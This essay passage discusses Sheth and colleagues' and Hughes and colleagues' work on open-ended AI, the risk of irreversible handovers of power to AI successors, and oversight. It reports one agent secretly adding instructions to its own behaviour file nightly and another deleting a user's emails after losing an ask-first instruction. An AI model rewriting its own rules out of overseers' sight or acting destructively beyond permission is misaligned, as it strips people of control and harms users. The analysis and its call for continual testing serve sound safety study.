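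Sheth and colleagues link the danger directly to the novelty condition and conclude that unpredictability is part of what makes a system open-ended. Hughes and colleagues agree that such systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design".

An overseer who keeps watching an open-ended system has some protection, because the system is also learnable. An assessor who approves an irreversible handover loses that protection, because anything she learns afterward comes too late to change her decision. In practice, she is an observer who has stopped learning. A successor that scores well on novelty is therefore harder to assess when the assessment matters most.

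Surprising behavior needn't be harmful. People who can't predict a chess champion's next move are still confident that she won't attack her opponent, because they know something about her character. A measure of novelty provides no such knowledge about a successor, whose character may also change. Observers can at least expect a machine that pursues a fixed reward to produce outcomes that earn a lot of it. Hughes and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to steer an open-ended system toward an objective effectively while keeping it open-ended.

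According to a report that Sheth and colleagues cite, an agent running on OpenClaw, a popular AI agent program, scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behavior. Nobody noticed for two weeks, so a ten-day trial would have missed it. Another agent lost an instruction to ask before acting when its working memory filled up. It began deleting its user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. These are anecdotes about systems that Sheth and colleagues consider only forerunners of open-ended AI, but both failures appeared during use, after the systems had changed from their initial setup.

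Sheth and colleagues go further and claim that no open-ended system can maximize speed, novelty and safety together. Their evidence is thin. They mention that OpenClaw's registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days of launch, and that an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. This shows that security didn't keep up with growth in one case, and careful management might have prevented that.

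Their practical suggestions are more persuasive. They recommend testing a system continually as it changes, and limiting how much novelty or complexity each new artifact can add, so that people have time to understand one before the next arrives. Both require somebody who can still stop the system. Developers could therefore hand over power in small, reversible steps and test the successor after each one. The successor would then face conditions increasingly like those it would eventually control, although no reversible step can test how it behaves once people can no longer take the power back.
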